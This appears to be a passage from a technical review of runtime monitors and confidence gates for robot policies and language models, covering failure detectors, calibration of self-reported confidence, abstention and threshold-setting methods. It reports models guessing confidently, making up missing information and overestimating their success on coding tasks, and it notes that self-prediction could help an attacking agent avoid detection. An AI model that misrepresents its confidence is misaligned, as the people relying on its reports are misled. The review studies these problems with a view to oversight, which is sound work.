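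ReAP had the highest balanced time-weighted accuracy in all four simulated settings, with scores from 0.651 to 0.780. The predictor uses the planned actions. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task, its score fell from 0.683 to 0.618.

However, looking ahead raised the score only slightly, from 0.671 with the detector alone to 0.683 with the predictor on OpenVLA, and from 0.750 to 0.755 on π0. The predictor forecast only one step ahead for OpenVLA and ten for π0, in runs that could last more than 500 steps. Forecasting 20 or 30 steps ahead made its results slightly worse.

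The training labels had a much larger effect on timing. Liu and colleagues gave the frames of a failed run a risk that rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. When they labeled every frame 1 instead, the detector's average alarm time moved from 45 to 95 percent of the way through the run, counting missed failures as 100 percent, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.744 to 0.669. For SAFE on OpenVLA, the same change moved the average alarm time from 64 to 93 percent but raised balanced accuracy from 0.687 to 0.797, above ReAP's 0.770.

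On a real two-armed robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.713 for folding cloth, 0.900 for stacking plates and 0.800 for picking up cubes. Liu and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each task. In simulation, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.677 on tasks missing from its training data.

### Comparing the monitors

The table summarizes these results, with accuracy given as balanced accuracy unless marked AUROC. "Onset" is the moment the run went wrong. The timings and false alarm rates for STAC, SAFE and ReAP come from Liu and colleagues' LIBERO-10 tests. The false alarm rates are calculated from the numbers of failures detected and the balanced accuracy.

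| Monitor | Training runs | Uses policy's internals | Typical alarm | False alarms | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Successes | No, but samples many plans | 8% of the run before onset | 78% | 0.58 | 0.55–0.72 |
| EqC | Successes, plus mixed runs to set the threshold | Yes, with special training | Not compared with onset | 8.5% | AUROC 0.92 | Scores separated in 50 runs |
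| SAFE | Both | Yes | 2–5% of the run after onset | About 11% | 0.69–0.87 | 0.68–0.89 |
| Hide-and-Seek | Both | Yes | Near onset | Limit set at 15–25% | 0.71–0.89 | 0.91–0.97 |
| Sparse features | Both | Yes | 10 steps after onset | 3% | AUROC 0.99 | AUROC 0.60–0.70 |
| Progress Probes | Successes | Yes | 60% of the way through the run | 5% | AUROC 0.91 | AUROC 0.78 |
| ReAP | Both | No | 4.5–8% of the run before onset | 5–27% | 0.77–0.87 | 0.71–0.90 |

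The rows are only roughly comparable because the robots, tasks and measures differ. Even the same monitor can perform very differently across studies. On new real-robot tasks, SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88 in tests by Park and colleagues, but an average AUROC of only 0.60 in tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues.

Training a monitor on failures probably helps, but collecting them on a real robot takes time and can damage equipment. Progress Probes and EqC do well enough in simulation to suggest that a team without recorded failures can still build a useful monitor. Lack of access to internals is a bigger obstacle for a customer using a closed policy, who would need something like ReAP or a separate vision-language model.

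### Recognizing a failure and foreseeing one

Most of these monitors detect failures that have already begun. In simulation, Ahmed and colleagues' monitor raised its alarms a median of 10 steps after onset on π0.5 and 17 to 28 steps after on OpenVLA. They define onset as either the last time the robot dropped the object or the point by which 90 percent of successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reached, whichever comes first. This definition can understate the delay, because a robot that is certain to miss the bowl may have made its mistake well before then.

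On average, ReAP's alarms came 8.1 percent of the run before the failure began on OpenVLA and 4.5 percent before it on π0, or about 43 and 24 steps in a 535-step run. FIPER, which combines a measure of how unfamiliar the images are with uncertainty about the planned actions, had a higher balanced accuracy on OpenVLA (0.808), but its alarms came almost half a run after the failure began. Liu and colleagues used a vision-language model to estimate when each failure began, so these lead times are approximate, and they exclude failures that the monitor missed.

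Some early alarms may be coincidences. On OpenVLA, ReAP raised a false alarm in about 27 percent of successful runs. If it raises unfounded alarms about as often in runs that later fail, those alarms count as early warnings even though the monitor detected no sign of the coming failure. A fair test of how early monitors detect coming failures would compare their lead times at the same low false alarm rate.

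Ahmed and colleagues come close to directly testing whether a monitor can predict failure before it happens. On two tasks, they showed their monitor only the opening frames of each run. Its AUROC was 0.72 on a task where a robot arm had to press a bell and every failed attempt stopped short of it. The AUROC was 0.58, barely better than guessing, on a task where two arms had to lift a pot and most failures came after both arms had grasped it.

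How long recording continues after a failure also helps explain the gap between simulation and real robots. Failed simulated runs usually continue to the time limit, and 64 to 66 percent of the frames in OpenVLA's failed runs came after the failure began. On the real robot, an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14 percent of the frames showed the failure. On the stove task, the best variant raised its alarms a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, or at about the moment the attempt went wrong. On the cup task, the best variant missed all four failures at the first cup but caught all six at the second.

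## Language models judging what they can do

Engineers attach a separate monitor to a robot's policy because the policy produces only movements, but anyone can ask a language model how likely it is to be right. This question can mean three different things.

| Question | When | What it estimates | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this answer right? | After the model answers | The chance that one particular answer is correct | P(True) |
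| Could I answer this question? | Before the model answers | The share of its possible answers that would be correct | P(IK), for "I know" |
| Would I finish this task? | Before, during or after a series of actions | The chance that the whole attempt succeeds | P(IS), for "I succeed" |

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True) and P(IK), and *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) added P(IS). If a model gets a trivia question right in three of ten attempts, its P(IK) for that question should be 0.3, but its P(True) should be close to 1 for each correct answer and close to 0 for each wrong one.

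### Where the estimates come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using softmax to give every possible next token a probability. If a question has lettered options, the probability of the letter B is the model's confidence in option B. Open questions are harder because the probability is divided among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington." Kadavath and colleagues therefore show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true," called P(True), as the model's confidence in that answer.

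Another method is to have the model write its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, including closed ones whose internals outsiders can't examine. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only these percentages for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but uses both percentages and internal activations for five open models.

Agreement among repeated answers can also help show whether a model knows the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. But a model can also make the same mistake repeatedly. When they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK," which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials.

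The last method is a probe, a small model that predicts correctness from the language model's activations. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used a simple one in *Correctness Is a Direction*. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from those for the right answer, then averaged the differences to get a single direction. A new answer's score is how far its activations point in that direction. The score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for token probabilities.

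This comparison favors the probe, which used 50 labeled examples while the token probabilities used none. The models were also small (1 to 8 billion parameters). The figures should be treated with caution because the paper is also listed under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests a much less favorable conclusion. Even in the favorable figures, a direction learned from science questions worked on similar exam questions but not on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, so a probe needs labeled examples of the kind of question it will be used on.

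### The 2022 results

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse, which suggests the models were better at comparing options than at judging each one separately.

P(True) was poorly calibrated at first, with typical values near 0.5. It became reasonably calibrated when the prompt included 20 worked examples. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially for short answers. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than answers in general.

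To train a model to estimate P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, for example, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know." The table gives the results for the largest model. In the table, "Four tasks" means answering trivia questions, doing arithmetic, filling in missing words and writing Python functions.

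| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School math problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

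After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probability estimates were far off. On the missing-word task, its Brier score was much worse than if it had always estimated 50 percent, because it gave low estimates to nearly everything. Training on all four tasks fixed most of these errors. The AUROC reached only 0.752 on the math problems, which were new to the model under both training setups.

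A model could do well on this test by learning which questions are hard for any model, without learning anything about itself. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two models of similar ability but different training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so each had some self-knowledge. But in *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025), models were generally poor at predicting their own responses, including which questions they would find difficult, and larger models were not consistently better.

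### Stated confidence in newer models

Some recent models give good confidence percentages, but others do not. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.117 to 0.141 for GPT-5, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.367. On the usual form of the score, that is worse than always stating 50 percent. Companies have released newer models since, so these scores don't describe the current best models.

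The models were also sometimes underconfident. On questions that nobody could know the answer to, the strongest models tended to give 25 percent, the lowest confidence available, although their guesses were right much more often than that.

Models that judge other models' output have also become more consistent. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the verdicts of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched their stated confidence better than the previous generation's did. But a judge can be consistently wrong, so this doesn't show that its confidence matches its accuracy.

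### Why training can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict a large collection of text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so the model can't infer them from other facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Models are often well calibrated after pretraining because it penalizes probabilities that don't match the text.

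Later training and testing usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average it scores slightly higher than "I don't know." Developers who optimize for such tests therefore encourage models to guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for an answer with made-up details.

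They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the answer has a probability p of being right, then

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

expected score > 0 when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t

Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the target t. A target of 0 carries no penalty for wrong answers, as in ordinary grading. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 0.9.

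Following the rule lowers accuracy as benchmarks usually measure it. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being right on each of 70 questions and a 20 percent chance on each of 30 others. If it answers everything, it gets 69 right and 31 wrong on average. If it declines the 30 hard questions, it gets 63 right and 7 wrong. Its accuracy falls by 6 percentage points, but it makes 24 fewer errors. With a target of 0.5, its score rises from 38 to 56.

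The rule assumes that the model estimates p well. A model that estimates p at 73 percent when it is really 35 percent will answer at a target of 0.5 and lose 0.3 points per question on average. Developers therefore also need ways to make the estimates more accurate.

Some ways of correcting calibration don't affect accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback was badly calibrated, but that temperature scaling with a constant of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Temperature scaling doesn't change which option the model rates most likely. Training for P(IK) is riskier because it adjusts the whole model, which could change its answers.

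Developers can also reward calibration directly during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs. For example, they could give 1 point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence. The model then maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability p that its answer is right, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model still benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right. In principle, rewarding calibration doesn't have to reduce accuracy, although real training may not reach this ideal.

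### Declining to answer

Some questions have no good answer, however capable the model is. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much medicine a dog needs at 5 mg per kilogram, without saying what the dog weighs. A competent model would ask for the weight. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with missing information, false premises or answers that nobody knows.

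The tests covered 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and o1. The share of unanswerable questions that models declined ranged from nearly all on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none on a medical set. Larger versions of Llama, a family of open models, did hardly any better than smaller ones. A Llama model classified each reply as declining or not, and it agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time, so small differences between models may not mean much.

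Training models to reason step by step made them decline to answer less often. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found an average drop of 24 percent. The drop also occurred in math and science, where reasoning made the models more accurate. The researchers suggest that rewards for definite, checkable answers cause this, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument. These models are now old, so the size of the drop may not apply to current ones.

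The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers, and they sometimes made up the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap and addresses it with a probe that estimates, after each segment of reasoning, the probability that the question is unanswerable. If that probability is high enough, the software intervenes to encourage the model to decline. Kirichenko and colleagues found that simply giving the model instructions that describe when to decline also helped, without causing many needless refusals.

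### Predicting success on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Barkan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate. The results may therefore not apply to models as people normally use them.

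They then offered each model a series of nine contracts. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and the model could decline. This is the scoring rule above with a target of 0.5. Half of the contracts were for tasks the model could solve, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. They told the models the result of each contract they accepted, but the models' average estimate stayed above 50 percent.

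Some models, notably Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5, still earned much more by the end, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. For example, a model that accepts 95 percent of the solvable tasks and 80 percent of the others earns 7.5 cents per contract. If it later accepts only 70 percent and 30 percent, it earns 20 cents, even if it is no better at ranking the tasks. The solvable tasks were ones that nearly all the models had solved, and the others were ones that nearly all had failed, so a model could do well by recognizing which tasks are generally difficult.

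Language models don't reliably get better at estimating their chance of success as they work through a long task, even though they gain information. Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 499 software repairs, asking for a new estimate after each action. Only four ranked the tasks by likelihood of success significantly better after finishing than after their first action, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

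Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder repairs and newer models. A second copy of the same model made the estimates, either before the attempt or after seeing the proposed repair. In one version, they told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
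| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Estimates made before the attempt ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that this is because a plausible repair reassures the reviewer. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. The 95 percent interval for GPT's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

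Claude's average estimate fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through an attempt to 17 percent three quarters of the way through. The estimates fell almost as much on failed attempts as on successful ones, so the drop is weak evidence that the model could tell when it was in trouble. The results may differ from those for Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models because those models judged their own work as they went along.

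Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence but more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, it lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs equally. Fitting a curve that converts the original estimates into observed success rates reduced the average gap between the two to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But this correction requires known outcomes, and it can't improve the ranking. With an AUROC of 0.58, most corrected estimates would be fairly close to 35 percent.

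A gate based on such estimates would achieve little. If the scores of good and bad repairs follow normal distributions with equal spread, accepting only the highest-scoring fifth of GPT's repairs would raise the success rate from 35 to about 44 percent.

Better estimates would also help attackers. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, which an agent is more likely to avoid if it can predict its failures.

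### Agents that act on their estimates

An agent can use an estimate of its competency to decide whether to proceed and to choose what to do next. Valiente and Pilly (2024) built two agents that do this in *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*. One controls a simulated robot arm. Its world model has an added output that predicts whether and how soon the arm will succeed. At each step, the agent adjusts its internal state in the direction that most increases predicted success, then picks an action based on the adjusted state.

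After training on ten tasks, this agent solved seven of ten new ones within 20 attempts each. Dreamer-v3, the same kind of agent without the added parts, solved none. Valiente and Pilly report an AUROC of 0.95 for MUSE's predictions and 0.63 for Dreamer-v3's. An AUROC requires both successes and failures, so the 0.63 can't come from Dreamer-v3's own attempts alone.

The other agent uses a language model to do household tasks in a text-based game. At each step, it writes five possible continuations, and a separate network estimates each one's chance of success. The agent then takes the first action of the highest-scoring one. In one example, it had just found a bowl it needed to clean. Taking the bowl again scored 0.63 and going to the sink scored 0.87, so it went to the sink.

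On 134 new tasks, this MUSE agent succeeded 84 percent of the time. Reflexion, an agent that writes notes about its mistakes but has no competency estimate, succeeded 45 percent of the time. After five practice attempts at each task, the AUROC of MUSE's estimates rose from 0.66 to 0.93, but its success rate rose only 6 points, to 90 percent. Reflexion's success rate rose by the same amount, to 51 percent. MUSE therefore had most of its lead before its estimates became good. Valiente and Pilly had also trained MUSE's language model on successful attempts, which could explain much of the lead. They did not test the agent without its competency estimates.

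MUSE picks whichever option has the highest estimate, even if the estimate is unreliable. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, instead ask whether an agent has enough evidence to follow its world model. They compare the action that the world model favors with a reference action, such as what the agent would otherwise do:

margin = predicted advantage − bound on the world model's error − estimation error

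The agent follows the world model only if the margin is positive. Suppose the predicted advantage is 10 points and the estimation error is 1. If the world model's error is at most 6 points, the margin is 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, and the agent follows the model. If the error could be 12 points, the margin could be −3, so the agent first gathers more evidence about the world model. Even a world model with high overall accuracy can fail this test, because a tiny error can reverse the choice between two nearly equal actions.

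Zhu and colleagues also prove that an agent can't always tell from its failures whether its world model or its decision-making was at fault. Two different worlds can produce identical records if they differ only in the results of actions the agent never tried.

The error bound comes from a set of past comparisons with known errors. If new cases resemble these, the chance that the agent accepts a change that doesn't help stays below a chosen limit. That chance is calculated over all proposed changes, not just the accepted ones. If the limit is 5 percent and the agent accepts 10 percent of proposals, up to half of the accepted changes could be useless or harmful.

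They tested the rule on benchmarks in which a model must call software tools correctly. The table gives the share of tasks that Llama 3.1 8B completed.

| When the agent uses its world model | BFCL v4 | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| Always | 22.5% | 50.8% |
| Confidence rule | 35.1% | 68.7% |
| Consistency rule | 46.4% | 80.1% |
| Dual-Frontier | 78.1% | 91.6% |

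The confidence and consistency rules helped on average, but on BFCL v4 both did much worse than ignoring the world model. Dual-Frontier was the only rule that helped on all three benchmarks. Some of its advantage may come from the extra evidence it gathers.

### Self-reports as a gate

The best evidence that a model's report could serve as a gate by itself comes from question answering. Kadavath and colleagues' filter on P(True) made the accepted answers much more accurate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated percentages were good on ConfidenceBench. Barkan and colleagues also found that models' decisions closely followed their stated estimates, so accurate estimates would lead to good decisions.

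But the filter worked best when the prompt contained worked examples, which someone had to label. Users also can't tell whether to trust an "80%" from Gemini 3.1 Pro more than an "80%" from Flash-Lite without a calibration test like ConfidenceBench. Good results on one kind of question don't guarantee good results on another. The model trained on trivia, for example, gave poor estimates for missing words.

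Models' predictions of success need to be checked against real outcomes even when other models give a second opinion. Before the coding attempts, Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed in 87 percent of cases on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct. When mistakes would be serious, it is therefore unsafe to use a model's self-report to decide whether to rely on it until someone has compared such reports with real outcomes on similar tasks. The comparison may also show, as it did for these coding agents, that self-reports predict success too weakly for any threshold to work well.

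## Choosing the threshold for a runtime gate

A gate turns a competency score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. If the score is high enough, the system acts on the model's answer. Otherwise it uses a fallback, such as stopping or calling a human. Raising the threshold blocks more mistakes but also discards more good answers, so the best setting depends on how harmful each outcome is.

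### Chow's rule

Suppose an error costs E, a refusal costs R and a correct answer costs nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being right, then

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × E

cost of refusing = R

Refusing is cheaper when (1 − p) × E is greater than R, so the system should

refuse if 1 − p > R / E

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should refuse whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.001, so it needs a competency of 0.999. In the earlier example of night images, an error is 10 times as bad as a refusal, so 0.9 is enough. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for language models is also Chow's rule, with a confidence target of 1 − R/E.

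The rule doesn't require an exact probability for every case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for refusing is a fifth of the penalty for an error. It is then enough to know that p is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the penalty for refusing depends on the input, which makes sense for a car that can stop more safely in some places than in others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) allows larger penalties for some errors than for others, and the system refuses when the expected loss exceeds the penalty for refusing. Labeling a pedestrian "cone" could then carry a larger penalty than labeling one "cyclist."

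The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. At strict thresholds, small errors in the probabilities lead to large losses. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1,000 and a refusal a loss of 1. If answers with a score of 0.999 are right only 99 percent of the time, acting on one loses 10 on average, ten times as much as refusing.

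The costs can be hard to state. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of disengaging a car's autopilot. It instead sets a maximum error rate and lets the gate accept as many cases as possible within that limit. A threshold on a calibrated score is still the best rule. According to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), no other rule based on the same score can meet the limit with fewer refusals.

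### Coverage and selective risk

Two figures describe how a gate performs:

coverage = accepted cases / all cases

selective risk = errors among accepted cases / accepted cases

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 1 percent of them are wrong. Its gate stops 90 percent of the wrong decisions and 5 percent of the correct ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,405 | 10 | 9,415 |
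| Refused | 495 | 90 | 585 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

Errors fall from 100 to 10, the selective risk is about 0.11 percent, and the coverage is about 94 percent. However, 85 percent of the refusals are unnecessary, because good decisions are far more common than bad ones. The gate prevents 90 errors but makes 585 refusals, so it is worth using if an error is more than 6.5 times as harmful as a refusal.

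Each threshold gives a coverage and a selective risk, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve. With a useless score, the curve is a flat line at the model's overall error rate. With a perfect score, the selective risk falls steadily as the gate refuses more cases, and reaches zero when it has refused all the errors. Real curves lie in between. The table gives points on the curves for three of Geifman and El-Yaniv's image classifiers, using softmax confidence as the score. It shows the share of test images the gate accepted at each target error rate.

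| Target error rate | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 88% | 96% |
| 10% | 100% | 60% | 65% |
| 5% | 96% | 45% | 49% |
| 2% | 85% | 21% | 26% |
| 1% | 79% | Not reported | Not reported |

Without a gate, the CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 6.5 percent of images, which already met the two loosest targets. To get the error rate on accepted images below 1 percent, it had to refuse 21 percent of images, nearly three quarters of which it would have classified correctly. The selective risk also depends on the choice of score. On ImageNet at 60 percent coverage, it was about 10 percent with softmax and more than 20 percent with Monte Carlo dropout.

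### A bound on the selective risk

An engineer who tries many thresholds on the same data may pick one that did well by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm allows for this. It works on labeled cases that the classifier has not trained on, called calibration data:

1. Sort the cases by confidence and put the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the errors among the accepted cases and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, using the exact binomial distribution.
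3. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. If not, raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the range of possible thresholds each time.

With 5,000 cases, this takes 13 rounds. Each round is another chance for a lucky result, so the algorithm divides the permitted probability of failure, δ, by 13. The selective risk is below the final bound with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The bound may still be above the target if the score ranks cases badly, so the user has to compare the two.

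Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.001, and the error rate on separate test images was below the bound in every experiment. But the published bounds look too low for that δ. For the 1 percent target on CIFAR-10, about 31 of 3,900 accepted calibration images were wrong, and the reported bound is 0.99 percent. The exact calculation gives about 1.3 percent for a δ of 0.001, and about 1.5 percent if δ is divided by 13. The calibration results therefore support the reported bound only at a confidence much lower than 99.9 percent.

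*Learn then Test*, a more general method, can limit the average of any bounded measure of error. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) uses it to set thresholds for a car's laser sensors. The procedure tests a list of thresholds from the strictest to the loosest and keeps the last one that passes before the first failure. Because engineers fix the order in advance and stop at the first failure, they don't have to divide δ by the number of thresholds.

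### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction produces a set of candidate answers and limits how often the set misses the right one. Suppose an engineer has 99 calibration images and wants the set to contain the true class 90 percent of the time. For each image, the engineer calculates a score for how badly the true class fits the model's output, such as one minus its softmax value. The threshold is the 90th smallest of these 99 scores. For a new image, the set contains every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

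This works because the new image's number is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when it joins the other 99, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of the old and new images is equally likely. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets.

A gate could act only when the set contains a single class. But the 90 percent figure applies to all the sets together, so the single-class sets can be right less often. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images get a set with every class, which always contains the true class, and the other 800 get a single class. If 900 of the 1,000 sets contain the true class, then 700 of the 800 single-class sets do, or 87.5 percent.

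Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to other measures of error, such as the share of a tumor's pixels that a model misses. They choose the least cautious setting for which

(total loss on n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the limit on the average loss and B is the largest possible loss on one case. Adding B allows for the largest possible loss on the new case. With 999 calibration cases, B = 1 and α = 0.01, the total calibration loss can be at most 9.

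The limit holds on average over many possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on images of polyps in the gut, with a limit of 10 percent on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normal, about 45 percent of the splits exceeded the limit, though some of that variation comes from the limited number of test images. A company that calibrates its system once has only one calibration set, so a high-probability bound is usually more suitable for a safety claim.

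Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never rises as the setting gets more cautious, and selective risk can rise. If one of ten accepted answers is wrong, the selective risk is 10 percent. If a stricter threshold removes five right answers and keeps the wrong one, it becomes 20 percent. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, deals with this by adding a correction to the permitted error rate:

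correction = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × K / (n + 1)

K is the expected number of places the threshold can move in the sorted list when one case drops out of the data. With α = 0.01 and K = 2, the correction is 0.4 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 0.04 for 10,000. The published formula should probably divide the correction by the coverage, since the proof limits errors as a share of all cases, including refused ones. At 50 percent coverage, that would double it.

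*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines a gate with conformal prediction to control the coverage and the risk among accepted cases. Both versions of the method met their targets in tests. The method gives no guarantee for refused cases, so the system still needs a fallback for them.

| Method | What it limits | How the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm | Error rate among accepted cases | With high probability over calibration sets |
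| *Learn then Test* | Average of a chosen loss | With high probability over calibration sets |
| Conformal prediction | How often the set misses the right answer | On average over calibration sets and new cases |
| Conformal risk control | Average of a loss that never rises with caution | On average over calibration sets and new cases |
| Angelopoulos's 2026 method | Error rate among accepted cases | On average, after the correction |

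None of these limits applies to a single case. In the example with 10,000 decisions, the selective risk is 0.11 percent, but all 10 remaining errors could be among 100 accepted decisions made in fog. The error rate in fog would then be 10 percent, even though the system stayed within the overall limit. Dividing the data by weather would reveal this, but the data can always be divided further, until the groups contain no calibration cases. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, note that no method with finite data can guarantee its coverage for every individual input.

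### How much evidence a claim requires

If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent accepted cases is (1 − r)^n. To claim a rate below r with 95 percent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 percent, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the selective risk is below 0.1 percent requires 2,995 accepted cases with no errors. A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates this number by dividing 3 by the rate. One error among the accepted cases raises the requirement to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. The 9,415 accepted decisions in the earlier example contained 10 errors, an observed rate of 0.11 percent, so they support only a claim that the selective risk is below 0.18 percent.

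Lowering the error rate requires far more data than raising the confidence level. Raising confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent increases the number of cases required from 2,995 to about 6,900, while lowering the error rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent increases it to about 30,000. Refused cases don't count toward these totals, so a gate that accepts a quarter of its inputs requires four times as many labeled cases as one that accepts everything.

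The cases also have to be independent, which is a serious problem for video. The 6,019 images in the nuScenes validation set come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, and successive images are half a second apart. Patel and Jung therefore count each scene as one case. To set a threshold for an error rate of 1 percent, they need at least 299 scenes without an error, and another 368 to test it, so the 150 scenes in the validation set are too few for either step.

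Extra assumptions can reduce the amount of data needed, but they may not hold. *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) assumes that a classifier's scores follow a normal distribution, then estimates the failure rate from their average and spread. In a simulation, the upper bound on the failure rate fell from 12.3 percent with 150 test cases to 7.9 percent with 300. Counting the errors gives 95 percent bounds of about 10.3 and 8.0 percent, so the assumption helped little there. It could help more when errors are too rare to count. On breast cancer data, however, the scores for malignant samples passed a test for normality, but those for benign samples did not.

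### When conditions change

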